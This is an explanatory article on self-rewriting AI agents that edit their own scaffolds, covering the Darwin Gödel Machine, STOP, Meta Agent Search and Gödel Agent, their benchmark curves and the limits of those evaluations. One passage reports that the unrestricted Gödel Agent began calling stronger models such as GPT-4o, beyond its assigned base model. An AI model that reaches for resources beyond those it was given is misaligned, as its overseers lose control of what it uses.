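# How far self-rewriting AI agents improve over repeated rounds of self-modification

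## What a self-rewriting agent changes and how its progress is plotted

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it run commands, open files and read the results before its next step. A self-rewriting agent can also edit that program, and from then on it works with the edited version. Researchers have built such agents since 2023. Many of these agents do programming work, since an agent that can repair other people's code can in principle repair its own. In a typical experiment, the agent edits itself repeatedly, and the researchers test every new version on the same programming problems and plot the scores.

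The language model inside the agent is its base model. In these experiments it is frozen, so its weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same for the whole run. The scaffold is everything around the base model that an agent or a programmer can edit: prompts, tools, memory and control code. Many 2026 papers call it the harness. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write the agent at time t as a pair, A_t = (θ_t, Σ_t), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold. An edit to the scaffold changes Σ_t to Σ_{t+1} and keeps the weights the same, so θ_{t+1} = θ_t.

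### A small agent and its editable parts

A working agent needs very little scaffold. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) starts with a seed agent, the version from which all others descend, that has a frozen model and two tools. One tool runs shell commands, which can list files, search them or start a test. The other opens and overwrites files. A single prompt gives the location of the code, a description of the problem and how to run the tests. The model then writes a command, and the scaffold executes it and returns the output. This repeats until the model signals that the problem is solved.

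This agent can also be given its own source code to fix. Suppose its failure logs show that it kept damaging long files by overwriting them to change one line. It could add a function to its editing tool that replaces one passage and leaves the rest of the file alone. The base model is no more capable than before, but the agent uses the better tool in every later task, including later attempts to edit itself.

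An edit of this kind is a self-modification because the agent makes it to its own scaffold and it persists. Persistence separates it from ordinary problem solving. An agent that fixes a bug on its third try has adapted, but it loses what it learned when the task ends. Ren and colleagues count such learning as temporary execution state and leave it out of their definition of self-improvement. If the agent instead writes "run the tests before you finish" into its own prompt file, the next version starts with that instruction. The change only has to outlast the task, so a later version may delete it.

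In this design the agent may rewrite its own Python code, which holds the prompts, the tools and the workflow. It may not change the outer program that stores earlier versions in an archive and picks the parent, the version to modify next. Zhang and colleagues designed that program by hand. They note that an agent with full use of Python could in principle rewrite its base model's training script, but they did not attempt this because training is expensive. Other systems have different limits, and some let the agent edit parts of the improvement procedure.

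### From proof to benchmark

The idea is much older than language models. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines, which would then design even better ones. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" but gave no algorithm for it. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO could rewrite its own rules of thumb, but it relied heavily on its user to interpret the output and discard unproductive rules. Ren and colleagues see the same difficulty in modern agents, which still need something to judge whether a change was good.

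Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, is a theoretical program that searches for rewrites of its own code and accepts one only after proving mathematically that it will increase the program's expected future reward. The proof must account for all the further rewrites that might follow. The machine can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs, if it first proves that the change is worthwhile.

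Nobody can supply such proofs for a real agent. Zhang and colleagues give the example of adding a seemingly useful tool for running tests. Its effect depends on the base model's training and the setting, and a tool that works well in one setup may confuse the agent in another. Current systems therefore build the new version and score it on a benchmark.

This makes the method usable but gives up the guarantee. A benchmark score comes from a limited number of tasks and depends partly on luck. It also measures only how well the new version solves problems today, whereas Schmidhuber's proof would cover its effect on all later rewrites. Zhang and colleagues therefore explicitly assume that an agent that scores higher on coding tasks should also be better at editing itself, since editing itself is a coding task.

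### Three curves from one run

One round of proposing, building and testing a new version is an iteration. A version's generation is the number of edits between it and the seed agent. The two numbers agree as long as each version descends from the one before it, and they come apart as soon as the versions branch. A run with five agents is enough to see this:

| Agent | Parent | Generation | Score (%) | Running best | Average so far |
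|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (seed) | none | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 30 | 30 | 25 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 25 | 30 | 25 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 40 | 40 | 28.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 35 | 40 | 30 |

Each iteration adds one agent, so agent 4 comes out of the fourth iteration but belongs to the second generation.

The running-best curve shows the highest score so far: 20, 30, 30, 40, 40. It can never fall. A stretch where it does not rise is a plateau, and this run has one between agents 1 and 2 and another after agent 3. Agent 4 scored five points higher than its parent, but the curve does not show this improvement because agent 3 had already scored higher than agent 4.

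The winner's lineage follows the ancestors of the best agent. Agent 3 descends from agent 2, which descends from agent 0, so this curve reads 20, 25, 40. It shows which edits the final result was built on. The curve rises at each step here, but it can also dip when an agent that scores below its parent has a strong descendant. Agent 2 was the weaker of the two first-generation agents, so a search that edited only the best agent so far would never have built agent 3. An experimenter can draw the lineage only in hindsight, because a new winner can change it. If a fifth iteration modified agent 4 and reached 45, the lineage would become 20, 30, 35, 45 and would no longer include agents 2 and 3.

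The average of all versions is 20, 25, 25, 28.75, then 30. It gives a better idea of what a typical edit does, and it falls when many edits do harm. Zhang and colleagues plotted all three curves for one of their runs, but they averaged only over agents that could still edit code. Leaving out the broken versions makes the run look better than it was.

Most reports lead with the running best score, which can rise by chance alone. If 80 equally good versions each had a 20% chance of solving any given task, and each were tested on 60 tasks, the highest score would be around 33%. The plot would show a climb from 20% to 33% even though the agent had not improved.

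The usual safeguard is to test agents on held-out tasks, whose results played no part in choosing which version to edit, how to edit it or which one to declare the winner. An agent whose high score came from luck, or from tricks that fit only the search tasks, loses its advantage on held-out tasks. A second benchmark can serve the same purpose if the search never used it.

### The two benchmarks and where their scores stand

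SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues, such as bug reports, from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code, and it has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. Some of these tests check the fix, and others check that nothing else broke. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), professional developers selected the tasks from a larger set in which many descriptions were unclear and many tests rejected valid solutions.

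Polyglot consists of 225 of the hardest exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust from Exercism, a website that teaches programming. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, a model that fails an exercise under the standard rules sees the test results and gets a second attempt. Zhang and colleagues allowed only one attempt, without test results, so their Polyglot scores are not directly comparable with those on the public leaderboard.

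Scores on SWE-bench Verified have nearly tripled in two years. When the benchmark came out in August 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of it with the best open-source scaffold. By February 2026 the record was 80.9%. On September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the leaderboard of Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* with 97.0%, ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro with 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 96.2%. Vals AI, which tests models independently, no longer runs the benchmark on new releases because the scores have saturated. Developers have also switched to newer tests. The main comparison table in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), from late November, omits SWE-bench Verified and includes tests such as Terminal-Bench 4.1 and FrontierCode 2.0.

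Not all of that rise reflects greater skill. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. Reviewers found that 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, had serious faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it checked could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. Claude Opus 5, which scored 97.0%, failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. It is hard to see how it could have done that without seeing some of the answers in training. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) recounts that OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor but withdrew the recommendation five months later, after an audit found that about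 30% of the benchmark's public tasks were broken.

Vals AI obtained its top scores with a scaffold that has a single shell tool, fewer tools than the seed agent of Zhang and colleagues had. That seed agent solved 20.0% of its SWE-bench Verified tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Since the scaffold with the higher scores is the simpler one, most of the gap between 20% and 97% must come from the base models, including whatever they memorized of the tasks. A score from 2025 is therefore weak evidence of what an agent could do now, but the rise within a run is still informative because the base model stayed the same.

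### What a flat curve could mean

Changing the scaffold can change an agent's score even when the model stays the same. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the original benchmark, ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a better one. The effect persists with stronger models. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), automatic edits to a coding agent's scaffold raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7 to 77.0 with no change to the model. But a more elaborate scaffold can also lower the score. On Vals AI's leaderboard, GPT 5.5 scored 82.6% with the single shell tool and 76.4% inside Codex, OpenAI's far more elaborate coding agent.

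So a self-rewriting agent has room to improve, and its running-best curve will usually rise at first. Over further iterations, the curve may keep rising or flatten. If it flattens, the frozen model may be the cause, since each base model plausibly has a ceiling, the best score that any scaffold could reach with it, and the search may reach that ceiling. Zhang and colleagues accept that their system is "inherently limited" by its base model, but leave open whether a longer run would have brought further gains.

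An agent's score can plateau because it keeps proposing poor edits although good ones exist, because the remaining tasks have faulty tests, or because an early version got a lucky score that later, better versions fail to beat. The plateau looks the same in each case, so telling them apart takes further experiments, such as putting a stronger base model into the finished scaffold or retesting the best versions on more tasks.

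Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that repeated optimization alone does not establish recursive improvement, in which each gain makes the system better at producing the next one. A fixed program that proposes edits could keep the score curve rising for a long time by working through the obvious ideas. For the improvement to be recursive, version 40 has to be better at writing version 41 than the seed agent would be, and the only way to find out is to give the seed agent the same task.

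## A program that improves programs, applied to itself: the Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) presented the oldest and smallest of these systems in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. By their account, it was the first to use a language model to rewrite the code that calls the model. The whole scaffold is one Python function of about twenty lines that prompts a language model for a better version of another program. It has no shell, no file editor and no software project to repair. *Dalek* (2026) describes STOP as a minimal form of the self-improvement loop, and *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) puts it at the small end of a range that extends to agents that rewrite their full codebase.

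The original experiments used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2024) added the open model Mixtral in a revised version of the paper. The scores below come from these models, which all date from 2023.

### A function that returns a better program

An improver is a program I with three inputs: a utility function u, a starting solution s and a language model L. It returns a new solution,

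s′ = I(u, s, L),

ideally one with u(s′) far above u(s). A solution is the text of a program, and the utility function gives that text a score. For a sorting program, the utility might be its speed on a set of test lists. The improver receives the utility both as a function that it can call and as a piece of text, usually the function's source code, that it can paste into a prompt. When Zelikman and colleagues replaced the source code with a plain English description, the model proposed fewer non-trivial improvements.

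The seed improver, I₀, is handwritten. It prompts the model with the starting solution and the utility function's source code, and requests a novel, non-trivial improvement. It requests several answers at once, extracts the code from each, scores them all with the utility function and returns the best. The starting solution is not among the candidates, so the seed improver returns a worse solution if every answer is worse than the original.

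Comparing two improvers requires a score for improvers, and the paper calls this score the meta-utility. For a collection D of downstream tasks, each with its own utility function and starting solution, it is

û(I) = (1/|D|) · Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over all tasks (u, s) in D.

If an improver turns three starting programs into programs that score 50, 60 and 70, its meta-utility is the average, 60. Meta-utility measures only the programs the improver produces, not how well its own code is written.

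### The improver as its own input

An improver is itself the text of a program, and û gives such texts a score. So û can take the place of u, and the improver's own code can take the place of s:

I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L).

In the first round, the seed improver takes its own source code as the starting solution. It sends that code to GPT-4 with a description of the meta-utility, and GPT-4 returns several rewritten improvers. The seed improver then scores each candidate with û, which runs the candidate on the downstream tasks. On each task, the candidate queries GPT-4 for programs, tests them and returns its best one. The candidate with the highest average score becomes I₁.

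In the second round, I₁ edits its own code to produce I₂. If GPT-4 wrote a loop into I₁ that keeps refining the best answer so far, I₁ also uses that loop to search for I₂. The process repeats for a number of rounds fixed in advance.

The description of û in the prompt has placeholders where the task and its solution would go. GPT-4 therefore cannot write the answer to a particular task into the improver, but candidates that happen to suit the task still score higher.

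This nesting requires many model calls. One version of the code in the paper allows 25 evaluations of candidate improvers per round, each with five attempts at the task and up to 25 model answers per attempt. The maximum is therefore 3,125 answers per round, consistent with the roughly 3,000 GPT-4 calls that Zelikman and colleagues report.

STOP has no archive. It keeps one improver at a time, and each successor replaces its parent even if it scores lower.

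### Learning parity with noise

The main experiment used a puzzle about strings of ten bits. A string's label is 1 if it has an odd number of 1s in a hidden set of positions, and 0 otherwise. If the hidden positions are 2 and 5, the string 0100000000 has the label 1 and 0100100000 has the label 0. A program receives 100 labeled strings, some with the wrong label, and has to predict the labels of 20 new ones.

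Without wrong labels, the puzzle is a system of linear equations that a standard method solves quickly. Researchers believe that wrong labels make it intractable for long strings, and *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) notes that cryptographers use this hardness as a standard assumption. But with ten bits there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rules, so a program can try them all. At the 5% noise level in the task description, the right rule would agree with about 95 of the 100 labels and a wrong one with about 50. A nearly perfect score was therefore possible, while guessing gives 50%.

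Zelikman and colleagues chose this task because it is quick to test and has fewer solutions online than better-known problems. A program's utility was its average accuracy on 20 random instances of the puzzle, under a short time limit. GPT-4's answers vary from call to call, so the collection D consisted of five identical copies of the task, and the meta-utility was the average over five attempts at it. For the reported scores, the researchers tested each improver on 50 instances that were not used in the search.

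With GPT-4, the seed improver scored 61%. The mean score across five independent runs rose over the first one to three rounds of self-improvement, although the score in a single run could fall from one round to the next.

Two simpler methods, each run ten times, serve as baselines. The chain-of-thought baseline, the seed improver with a single answer and no scoring, reached 57.7% when its code ran without errors and 49.6% with the errors counted. The greedy improver makes as many calls as the rules permit, keeps the best answer and repeats from there until the budget runs out. It reached 64.2%. Choosing among several answers thus added roughly three points, and repeating the procedure added about three more. The greedy improver is the harder baseline to beat, because a rewritten improver could gain about as much just by using more of its budget.

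### The same loop with weaker models

The mean score fell for both GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, each tested in 25 runs of the same procedure. Only three of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs (12%) gained at least 3%.

With the seed improver, GPT-3.5 had scored 65% and GPT-4 had scored 61%. Zelikman and colleagues attribute this mainly to GPT-4's tendency to write elaborate programs that ran out of time, such as one that trained a neural network for a thousand epochs. GPT-3.5 was still worse at rewriting the improver, despite its higher starting score. This counts against the Darwin Gödel Machine's assumption that better coders are also better self-editors, but only indirectly, because it compares two models rather than two versions of one agent.

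GPT-3.5's ideas were mostly reasonable, but its code was often too simple or wrong. One of its improvers replaced strings at random in a few lines of whatever program it received. This did little damage to a short parity program but ruined the improver's own code, which was much longer.

In other runs, most candidates made things worse, and the winner was an improver that accidentally returned its input unchanged. Because it also returns its own code unchanged, every later round produces the same improver, and the curve stays flat even if far better scaffolds exist for the same model.

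Mixtral's scores declined more slowly, partly because many of its edits barely changed anything. These edits reworded the prompt, improved the documentation or stored results for reuse.

The researchers judged from the GPT-3.5 results that STOP was unlikely to work consistently with any open model of the time. They thought a stronger scaffold and a larger budget might in principle make up for some of a weak model's limits, but did not test this.

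### Transfer to other tasks

To test whether self-improvement had produced tricks useful only for parity, Zelikman and colleagues took one of the better improvers, from four rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4, and applied it unchanged to five new tasks.

| Task | Starting program (%) | After the seed improver (%) | After the improved improver (%) | Improved over seed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
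| 3SAT | 0 | 21.2 | 75.1 | 53.9 |
| Parity without noise | 50.0 | 59.3 | 81.7 | 22.4 |
| Maxcut | 0 | 58.7 | 74.2 | 15.5 |
| String grid distance | 43.9 | 44.3 | 56.7 | 12.4 |
| Modified quadratic assignment | 20.4 | 20.6 | 22.1 | 1.5 |

The improved improver did better than the original on all five tasks. Its largest gain was on 3SAT, where a program has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long logical formula. Its smallest was on the quadratic assignment task, where a program has to find the best placement of facilities at a set of locations. The starting program for that task, written by GPT-4, was already a fairly sophisticated search, and neither improver made it much better.

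The search never used these tasks, so a lucky score during the search cannot explain the gains. But the seed improver requests one batch of answers from GPT-4, while the improved one requests three, each at a different temperature (the setting that controls how much the answers vary). The improved one therefore had three times as many programs to choose from, which should raise the best score by itself. The table does not include a greedy improver on the same five tasks, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the extra answers.

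### Better at tasks, or better at self-editing

STOP rests on the intuition that an improver that is good at improving other programs will also be good at improving itself, but the meta-utility measures only the first ability. An improver can have the first ability without the second because its own code is longer than a parity solver and contains prompts with further code inside them. GPT-3.5's random string replacement did little harm to the short program but a lot to the long one. Similarly, I₂ could beat I₁ on parity and still write a worse successor.

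The second ability is hard to define without going in a circle, because an improver is good at improving improvers if the improvers it produces are also good at improving improvers. In an appendix, Zelikman and colleagues avoid this by flipping a weighted coin. If it lands heads, which has probability λ, they score the improver on the downstream tasks. Otherwise, the improver rewrites itself and they flip again for the result. With λ = 1/2, half the weight goes to the improver's own task performance, a quarter to its successor's, an eighth to the next one's, and so on. This score is well defined and rewards an improver for the quality of its descendants. But it takes more computation to evaluate, and the experiments used the simpler meta-utility.

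Even so, STOP's experiment was more careful than most. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 20 established works on self-improving AI. Of the eight that claimed a better improvement procedure, only STOP compared earlier and later improvers on identical starting material with a matched budget. Chen and colleagues called the result mixed because the self-improved version helped with GPT-4 but not with the two weaker models.

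That comparison used parity programs as the starting material, so it shows only that GPT-4's later improvers were better at improving parity programs. To test whether they were also better at improving improvers, one could give I₀ and I₃ the same improver to rewrite. A STOP run alone cannot answer this, because each improver edits only itself. Chen and colleagues prove that when the editor and the edited code always change together, one cannot tell from the scores whether the editor is better or the starting point is easier. Later work such as *Hyperagents* (2026) examines whether the ability to improve grows.

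### A frozen model and a short run

Zelikman and colleagues write that STOP is "not full recursive self-improvement" because the language model stays the same, whereas the machines that Good and Schmidhuber imagined could refine every part of themselves. The researchers did not believe that STOP's scaffolds were better than those experts build by hand. They considered it plausible that someone could add fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights, to the loop.

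A frozen model should limit the gains at some point, but a mean over five runs that rises for up to three rounds is too little data to locate that point. Over so few rounds, a steady climb would look much like a curve about to flatten, and individual runs are too noisy to tell the two apart.

The edits give mixed evidence on whether improvement plateaus. GPT-4 wrote well-known search methods such as beam search and genetic algorithms into its improvers, and later rounds mostly refined the existing idea. Zelikman and colleagues observed that the scale and creativity of the changes appeared to decline, even though the seed prompt required novelty, which would suggest a plateau. But in a run of ten rounds, one improver began alternating between exploring new solutions and refining known ones only in the seventh, after a series of smaller changes, so an experiment that stopped after three rounds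 would have missed it.

Longer runs were expensive. Even for a ten-bit puzzle, each round took about 3,000 GPT-4 calls, so five runs of three rounds add up to about 45,000 calls.

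## A fixed designer and an agent that edits itself while running: Meta Agent Search and Gödel Agent

Most of STOP's runs lasted only a few rounds. Two systems from 2024, Meta Agent Search and Gödel Agent, ran for up to 30 iterations. In Meta Agent Search, one meta-agent writes new agents throughout the run, and its own code never changes. Gödel Agent can rewrite all of its code while it runs, including the routine that decides on edits. Both teams used the same four benchmarks, with GPT-4o to write the code and GPT-3.5 to answer the questions.

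### One designer and a growing archive

In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) proposed a research area of the same name (ADAS), in which a search algorithm designs agents in place of a person. An ADAS method has a search space (the agents it can express), a search algorithm and an evaluation function that scores the agents it finds. Most earlier methods searched only over prompts, so they could not find an agent with a different workflow. Hu and colleagues search over Python code, which can in principle express any agent.

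In Meta Agent Search, a framework of under 100 lines of code handles queries to the language model, and the meta-agent only has to write one function, called "forward", that takes a task and returns an answer. The function might just prompt the model to reason step by step, or it might also ask the model to criticize its answer in a second query and correct it in a third.

The archive starts with hand-made agents. One uses chain-of-thought, where the model writes out its reasoning before the answer. Another uses self-consistency, which collects several chain-of-thought answers and combines them, for example by majority vote. Each iteration then has five steps:

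1. The meta-agent reads the archive, which lists the earlier agents with their scores.
2. It describes an idea for a new agent, names it and writes the forward function.
3. It reviews the draft twice. In the first review it checks whether the design is new compared with the archive, and replaces it if not. In both reviews it looks for coding mistakes.
4. The framework runs the agent on a set of validation questions. If the code crashes, the meta-agent reads the error message and tries again, up to five times.
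5. The agent goes into the archive with its score.

Meta Agent Search has no rule for choosing a parent. The meta-agent sees the whole archive and may borrow from any agent in it, so a new agent can have several ancestors or none, and its generation is not well defined.

As *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) points out, this archive holds only agents that solve tasks, not versions of the meta-agent. The same GPT-4o writes the first design and the thirtieth, with the same instructions, and only the archive it is given has grown. So, strictly speaking, Meta Agent Search involves no self-modification. Hu and colleagues call improving the meta-agent itself "higher-order ADAS" and leave it to future work.

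### Gains over hand-made agents

Hu and colleagues ran a separate search of 30 iterations on each of four benchmarks. DROP tests reading comprehension and is scored by F1, which gives partial credit for partly correct answers. MGSM has grade-school math problems in several languages, MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. For GPQA, the search used 32 questions and the final test used 166 others. For each of the other three benchmarks, the search used 128 questions and the final test used 800.

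| Benchmark | Best hand-made agent | Meta Agent Search | Meta Agent Search, empty archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (F1) | 65.8 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
| MGSM (%) | 39.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| MMLU (%) | 65.9 | 69.6 | 68.5 |
| GPQA (%) | 31.6 | 34.6 | 32.7 |

The gains on DROP and MGSM are large, but those on MMLU and GPQA could be chance, since each score has a margin of error of about three points. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer many of the harder questions, which no scaffold can supply. It had enough knowledge for the reading and math questions but made slips, which a well-designed agent can catch. The researchers expected the knowledge problem to shrink as models improved.

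The last column comes from runs without hand-made agents in the archive. These runs still beat every hand-made agent, and on MGSM they beat the standard run by 14 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that the meta-agent explored more widely without examples to imitate. Results could also vary a lot from run to run, in which case one search per benchmark is weak evidence of the size of the gain.

The math designs worked on problems the search had never used. The best MGSM agent scored 69.5% on GSM8K, another set of grade-school problems, compared with 43.6% for the best hand-made agent. On GPQA, however, all three top MGSM agents scored below the best hand-made one.

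### The shape of the curve

The progress curve in the paper comes from a fifth benchmark, ARC, whose puzzles show a few colored grids before and after a transformation. The agent must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Hu and colleagues ran 25 iterations with 20 small puzzles and tested every agent on 60 others. The best hand-made agent solved 8.0% of these, and the best discovered agent solved 13.7%.

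Some of the ideas behind the best agent came early. In iteration 3, the meta-agent wrote an agent that drafts several answers, refines them and combines the best. Later designs tended to reuse this pattern. Iterations 5, 11 and 12 each introduced a new kind of feedback on draft answers. None of these designs scored well at first, but the best agent combined all three kinds of feedback.

The rise of 5.7 percentage points is small, equal to between three and four of the 60 puzzles. Hu and colleagues also picked their top agents by test accuracy, so the test puzzles were not fully held out and luck could have raised the winning score. But the designs carried over to a stronger model. With GPT-4o in place of GPT-3.5, the top three agents solved between 30.0% and 37.0% of the puzzles, while the best hand-made agent solved 23.0%.

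Other teams have since run the same algorithm. In *Weak-for-Strong*, Nie, Feng and colleagues (2025) compared runs of 15 and 30 iterations. The longer run scored 2.0 to 6.6 points higher on all five math benchmarks, so the search was still finding better designs after iteration 15. But the scores of individual designs were erratic, and many scored zero.

Results are worse with newer models. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the search on GPQA with GPT-5 and found that validation accuracy often peaked early and then fell. They attributed the peaks to lucky iterations. This is plausible because the validation set had only 32 questions, so an agent with a true accuracy of 85% would typically score about six points above or below that by chance.

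On the GPQA test questions, the agents from these searches averaged 85.2%, while plain self-consistency with five answers reached 87.4%. The search cost $832 and self-consistency $46. The comparison slightly favors self-consistency, since Jwalapuram and colleagues report its best observed score. Even so, GPT-5 clearly has much of the scientific knowledge that GPT-3.5 lacked, and the search still added nothing, which counts against the expectation that the search would help more with better models on such questions. On HLE-Maths, a set of much harder math problems, the search did slightly better than self-consistency, 34.6% against 33.9%.

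*Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (2026) adapted the search to embodied agents, which act in physical or simulated surroundings. In one setting, 20 iterations produced no agent better than the starting one.

### Whether the archive helps

Meta Agent Search assumes that the meta-agent learns from earlier designs. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) tested this by changing what the meta-agent could read. In the cumulative version, the original method, it saw every earlier design. In the parallel version, it saw only the seven hand-made agents and none of its own designs. In the evolutionary version, it saw the seven best agents so far.

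El and colleagues kept the original models and benchmarks and ran each version three times for 30 iterations. In every run they took the agent with the best score on the search questions and tested it on new ones:

| Benchmark | Best hand-made agent | Cumulative | Parallel | Evolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (F1) | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM (%) | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU (%) | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
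| GPQA (%) | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

The original method did worst on average. On MGSM it barely improved on the hand-made agents, whereas Hu and colleagues had reported a 14-point gain. Its typical design was also weaker, with the 15 best agents from a cumulative run averaging 22.4% on the MGSM search questions, compared with 39.8% for a parallel run.

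A rising improvement curve does not show that the search builds on what it has found. Without access to its earlier designs, the meta-agent makes 30 separate attempts whose order doesn't matter, yet the curve of the best score so far would still climb. The ARC designs did reuse earlier ideas, but that alone does not prove the reuse helped.

El and colleagues conclude that the evolutionary version improves performance further. Its best agents averaged slightly higher than those of the parallel version on the questions used in the search (60.3 against 60.0), but lower on the new questions (55.2 against 55.9). With three runs each, neither difference is strong evidence. Nie and colleagues also found that methods of this kind sometimes did no better than sampling designs at random.

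A run produces many agents, and a user normally keeps only one. If the agents had different strengths, the user could instead send each question to the agent best suited to it. El and colleagues checked whether they did by comparing which questions each agent got right. The agents mostly succeeded on the same questions, especially in the evolutionary version, where each new design started from the same few best agents.

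For each version, about 95% of the search questions were solved by at least one of the 90 agents from the three runs. On a four-choice question, 90 agents guessing at random would almost certainly include a correct one, so this figure is weak evidence that the agents have much unused ability.

### When a design pays for itself

A search costs money before the agent has answered a single real question. Hu and colleagues spent about $300 per benchmark and $500 on ARC, mostly on testing the candidates. If the design costs C₀ and each question then costs c, the bill for n questions is

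C₀ + n·c.

El and colleagues divided this cost by the number of correct answers and looked for when the designed agent becomes cheaper than the hand-made one. Suppose a hand-made agent costs 1 cent per question and gets half of them right, so each correct answer costs 2 cents. A designed agent costs 1.1 cents per question and gets 60% right, so each correct answer costs about 1.83 cents. If designing the agent cost $20, it breaks even after 20,000 questions.

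In the experiments, the designed agents broke even only on DROP and MMLU, after about 15,000 questions, and only in the parallel version. In every other case, they cost more per question and their extra accuracy was too small to compensate. In the cumulative version, each new design also cost more than the last because the meta-agent had to read an ever longer archive. This calculation considers only the cost per correct answer, and a user who needs the highest accuracy might accept the extra cost.

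### An agent that patches itself in memory

*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that a fixed designer limits the search to what people built into that designer. Its agent is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but it tests its changes instead of proving that they help.

They write π for the policy, the code that solves the tasks, and I for the routine that improves it. In a system with a fixed designer, only the policy changes:

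π_{t+1} = I(π_t, r_t),

where r_t is the score of the current policy. In Gödel Agent, the routine takes its own code as an input and may return a new version of it:

(π_{t+1}, I_{t+1}) = I_t(π_t, I_t, r_t, g),

where g is the goal, a prompt that encourages the agent to keep improving.

Gödel Agent edits itself by monkey patching, which means replacing parts of a program while it runs. In Python, a function's name is a label that points to code in memory. A running program can point the label at new code, and later calls to that name run the new version, without a restart or any change to the files on disk.

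However, a function that is already running finishes with its old code. If the agent's main routine were one long loop, a patch to it would have no effect until the loop ended. Yin and colleagues therefore wrote the routine as a recursive function, one that calls itself, so that each new call uses the version in memory at that moment.

At each step, GPT-4o chooses one of four basic actions: reading the agent's current code from memory, testing the policy on the validation questions, replacing code, or going on to the next round. Yin and colleagues also supplied some aids. The final MGSM score fell by 14.8 points without the aid that catches errors and passes them on to the next step, and by 13.4 points without the one for reasoning before acting. Ready-made tools for running code and calling a language model mattered less, because the agent could write its own.

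The design still uses human knowledge. The goal prompt lists several known techniques as recommendations, including debate between models and assigning expert roles. Both are among the hand-made agents in Hu and colleagues' archive.

### Results beside Meta Agent Search

Gödel Agent began each task with a simple chain-of-thought policy. Yin and colleagues ran it six times per benchmark, with at most 30 iterations per run. They took the scores for Meta Agent Search from Hu and colleagues' paper.

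| Benchmark | Meta Agent Search | Gödel Agent, GPT-3.5 only | Gödel Agent, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (F1) | 79.4 | 80.9 | 90.5 |
| MGSM (%) | 53.4 | 64.2 | 90.6 |
| MMLU (%) | 69.6 | 70.9 | 87.9 |
| GPQA (%) | 34.6 | 34.9 | 55.7 |

The unrestricted version did so well mainly because it began to call stronger models, such as GPT-4o, on some tasks. This amounts to changing the base model, so these scores do not show how much a better scaffold can improve a frozen base model.

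With GPT-3.5 only, Gödel Agent was clearly ahead of Meta Agent Search on MGSM and about level elsewhere. But the MGSM lead depends on which Meta Agent Search run is used for comparison. Starting with an empty archive, Meta Agent Search reached 67.5%, slightly more than Gödel Agent's 64.2%. This is arguably the fairer comparison, since Gödel Agent also started without a library of hand-made agents.

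The best MGSM policy simply requests five answers from GPT-3.5 and returns the most common one. Its prompt instructs the model to explain and verify each step and to give an integer. This is self-consistency with a few extra instructions, yet the hand-made self-consistency agent scored only 28.2% in Hu and colleagues' tests. Much of the 36-point gap probably comes from the format of the answers or from differences between the two test setups. According to one of Gödel Agent's logs, a policy with a single query and the integer rule already scored 45% on the validation questions. Part of the gain over hand-made agents may therefore come from fixing a weak prompt.

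Yin and colleagues put the cost of a full 30-iteration run of Gödel Agent on the four benchmarks at about $15, compared with $300 for Meta Agent Search. Most of the $15 came from the agent rereading its growing history.

### Gödel Agent's curves

On MGSM, accuracy rose over 30 iterations, with temporary dips. Yin and colleagues also drew 30 independent samples using the initial policy's prompts, and accuracy stayed at around 30%. This shows that repetition alone does not improve the starting agent, but not that the agent learned from its earlier edits. Testing that would require a comparison with 30 fresh attempts at a new design, as in El and colleagues' parallel version.

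Some of the intermediate edits were poor. In one MGSM run, the policy at iteration 6 no longer used a language model. It searched the problem for English words such as "total" or "less" and added or subtracted the numbers accordingly, even though the benchmark is multilingual. By iteration 20 the policy was querying a model again, but a comment in its code gave the prompt a nonsensical description, "rabbit-proof syntax tactline".

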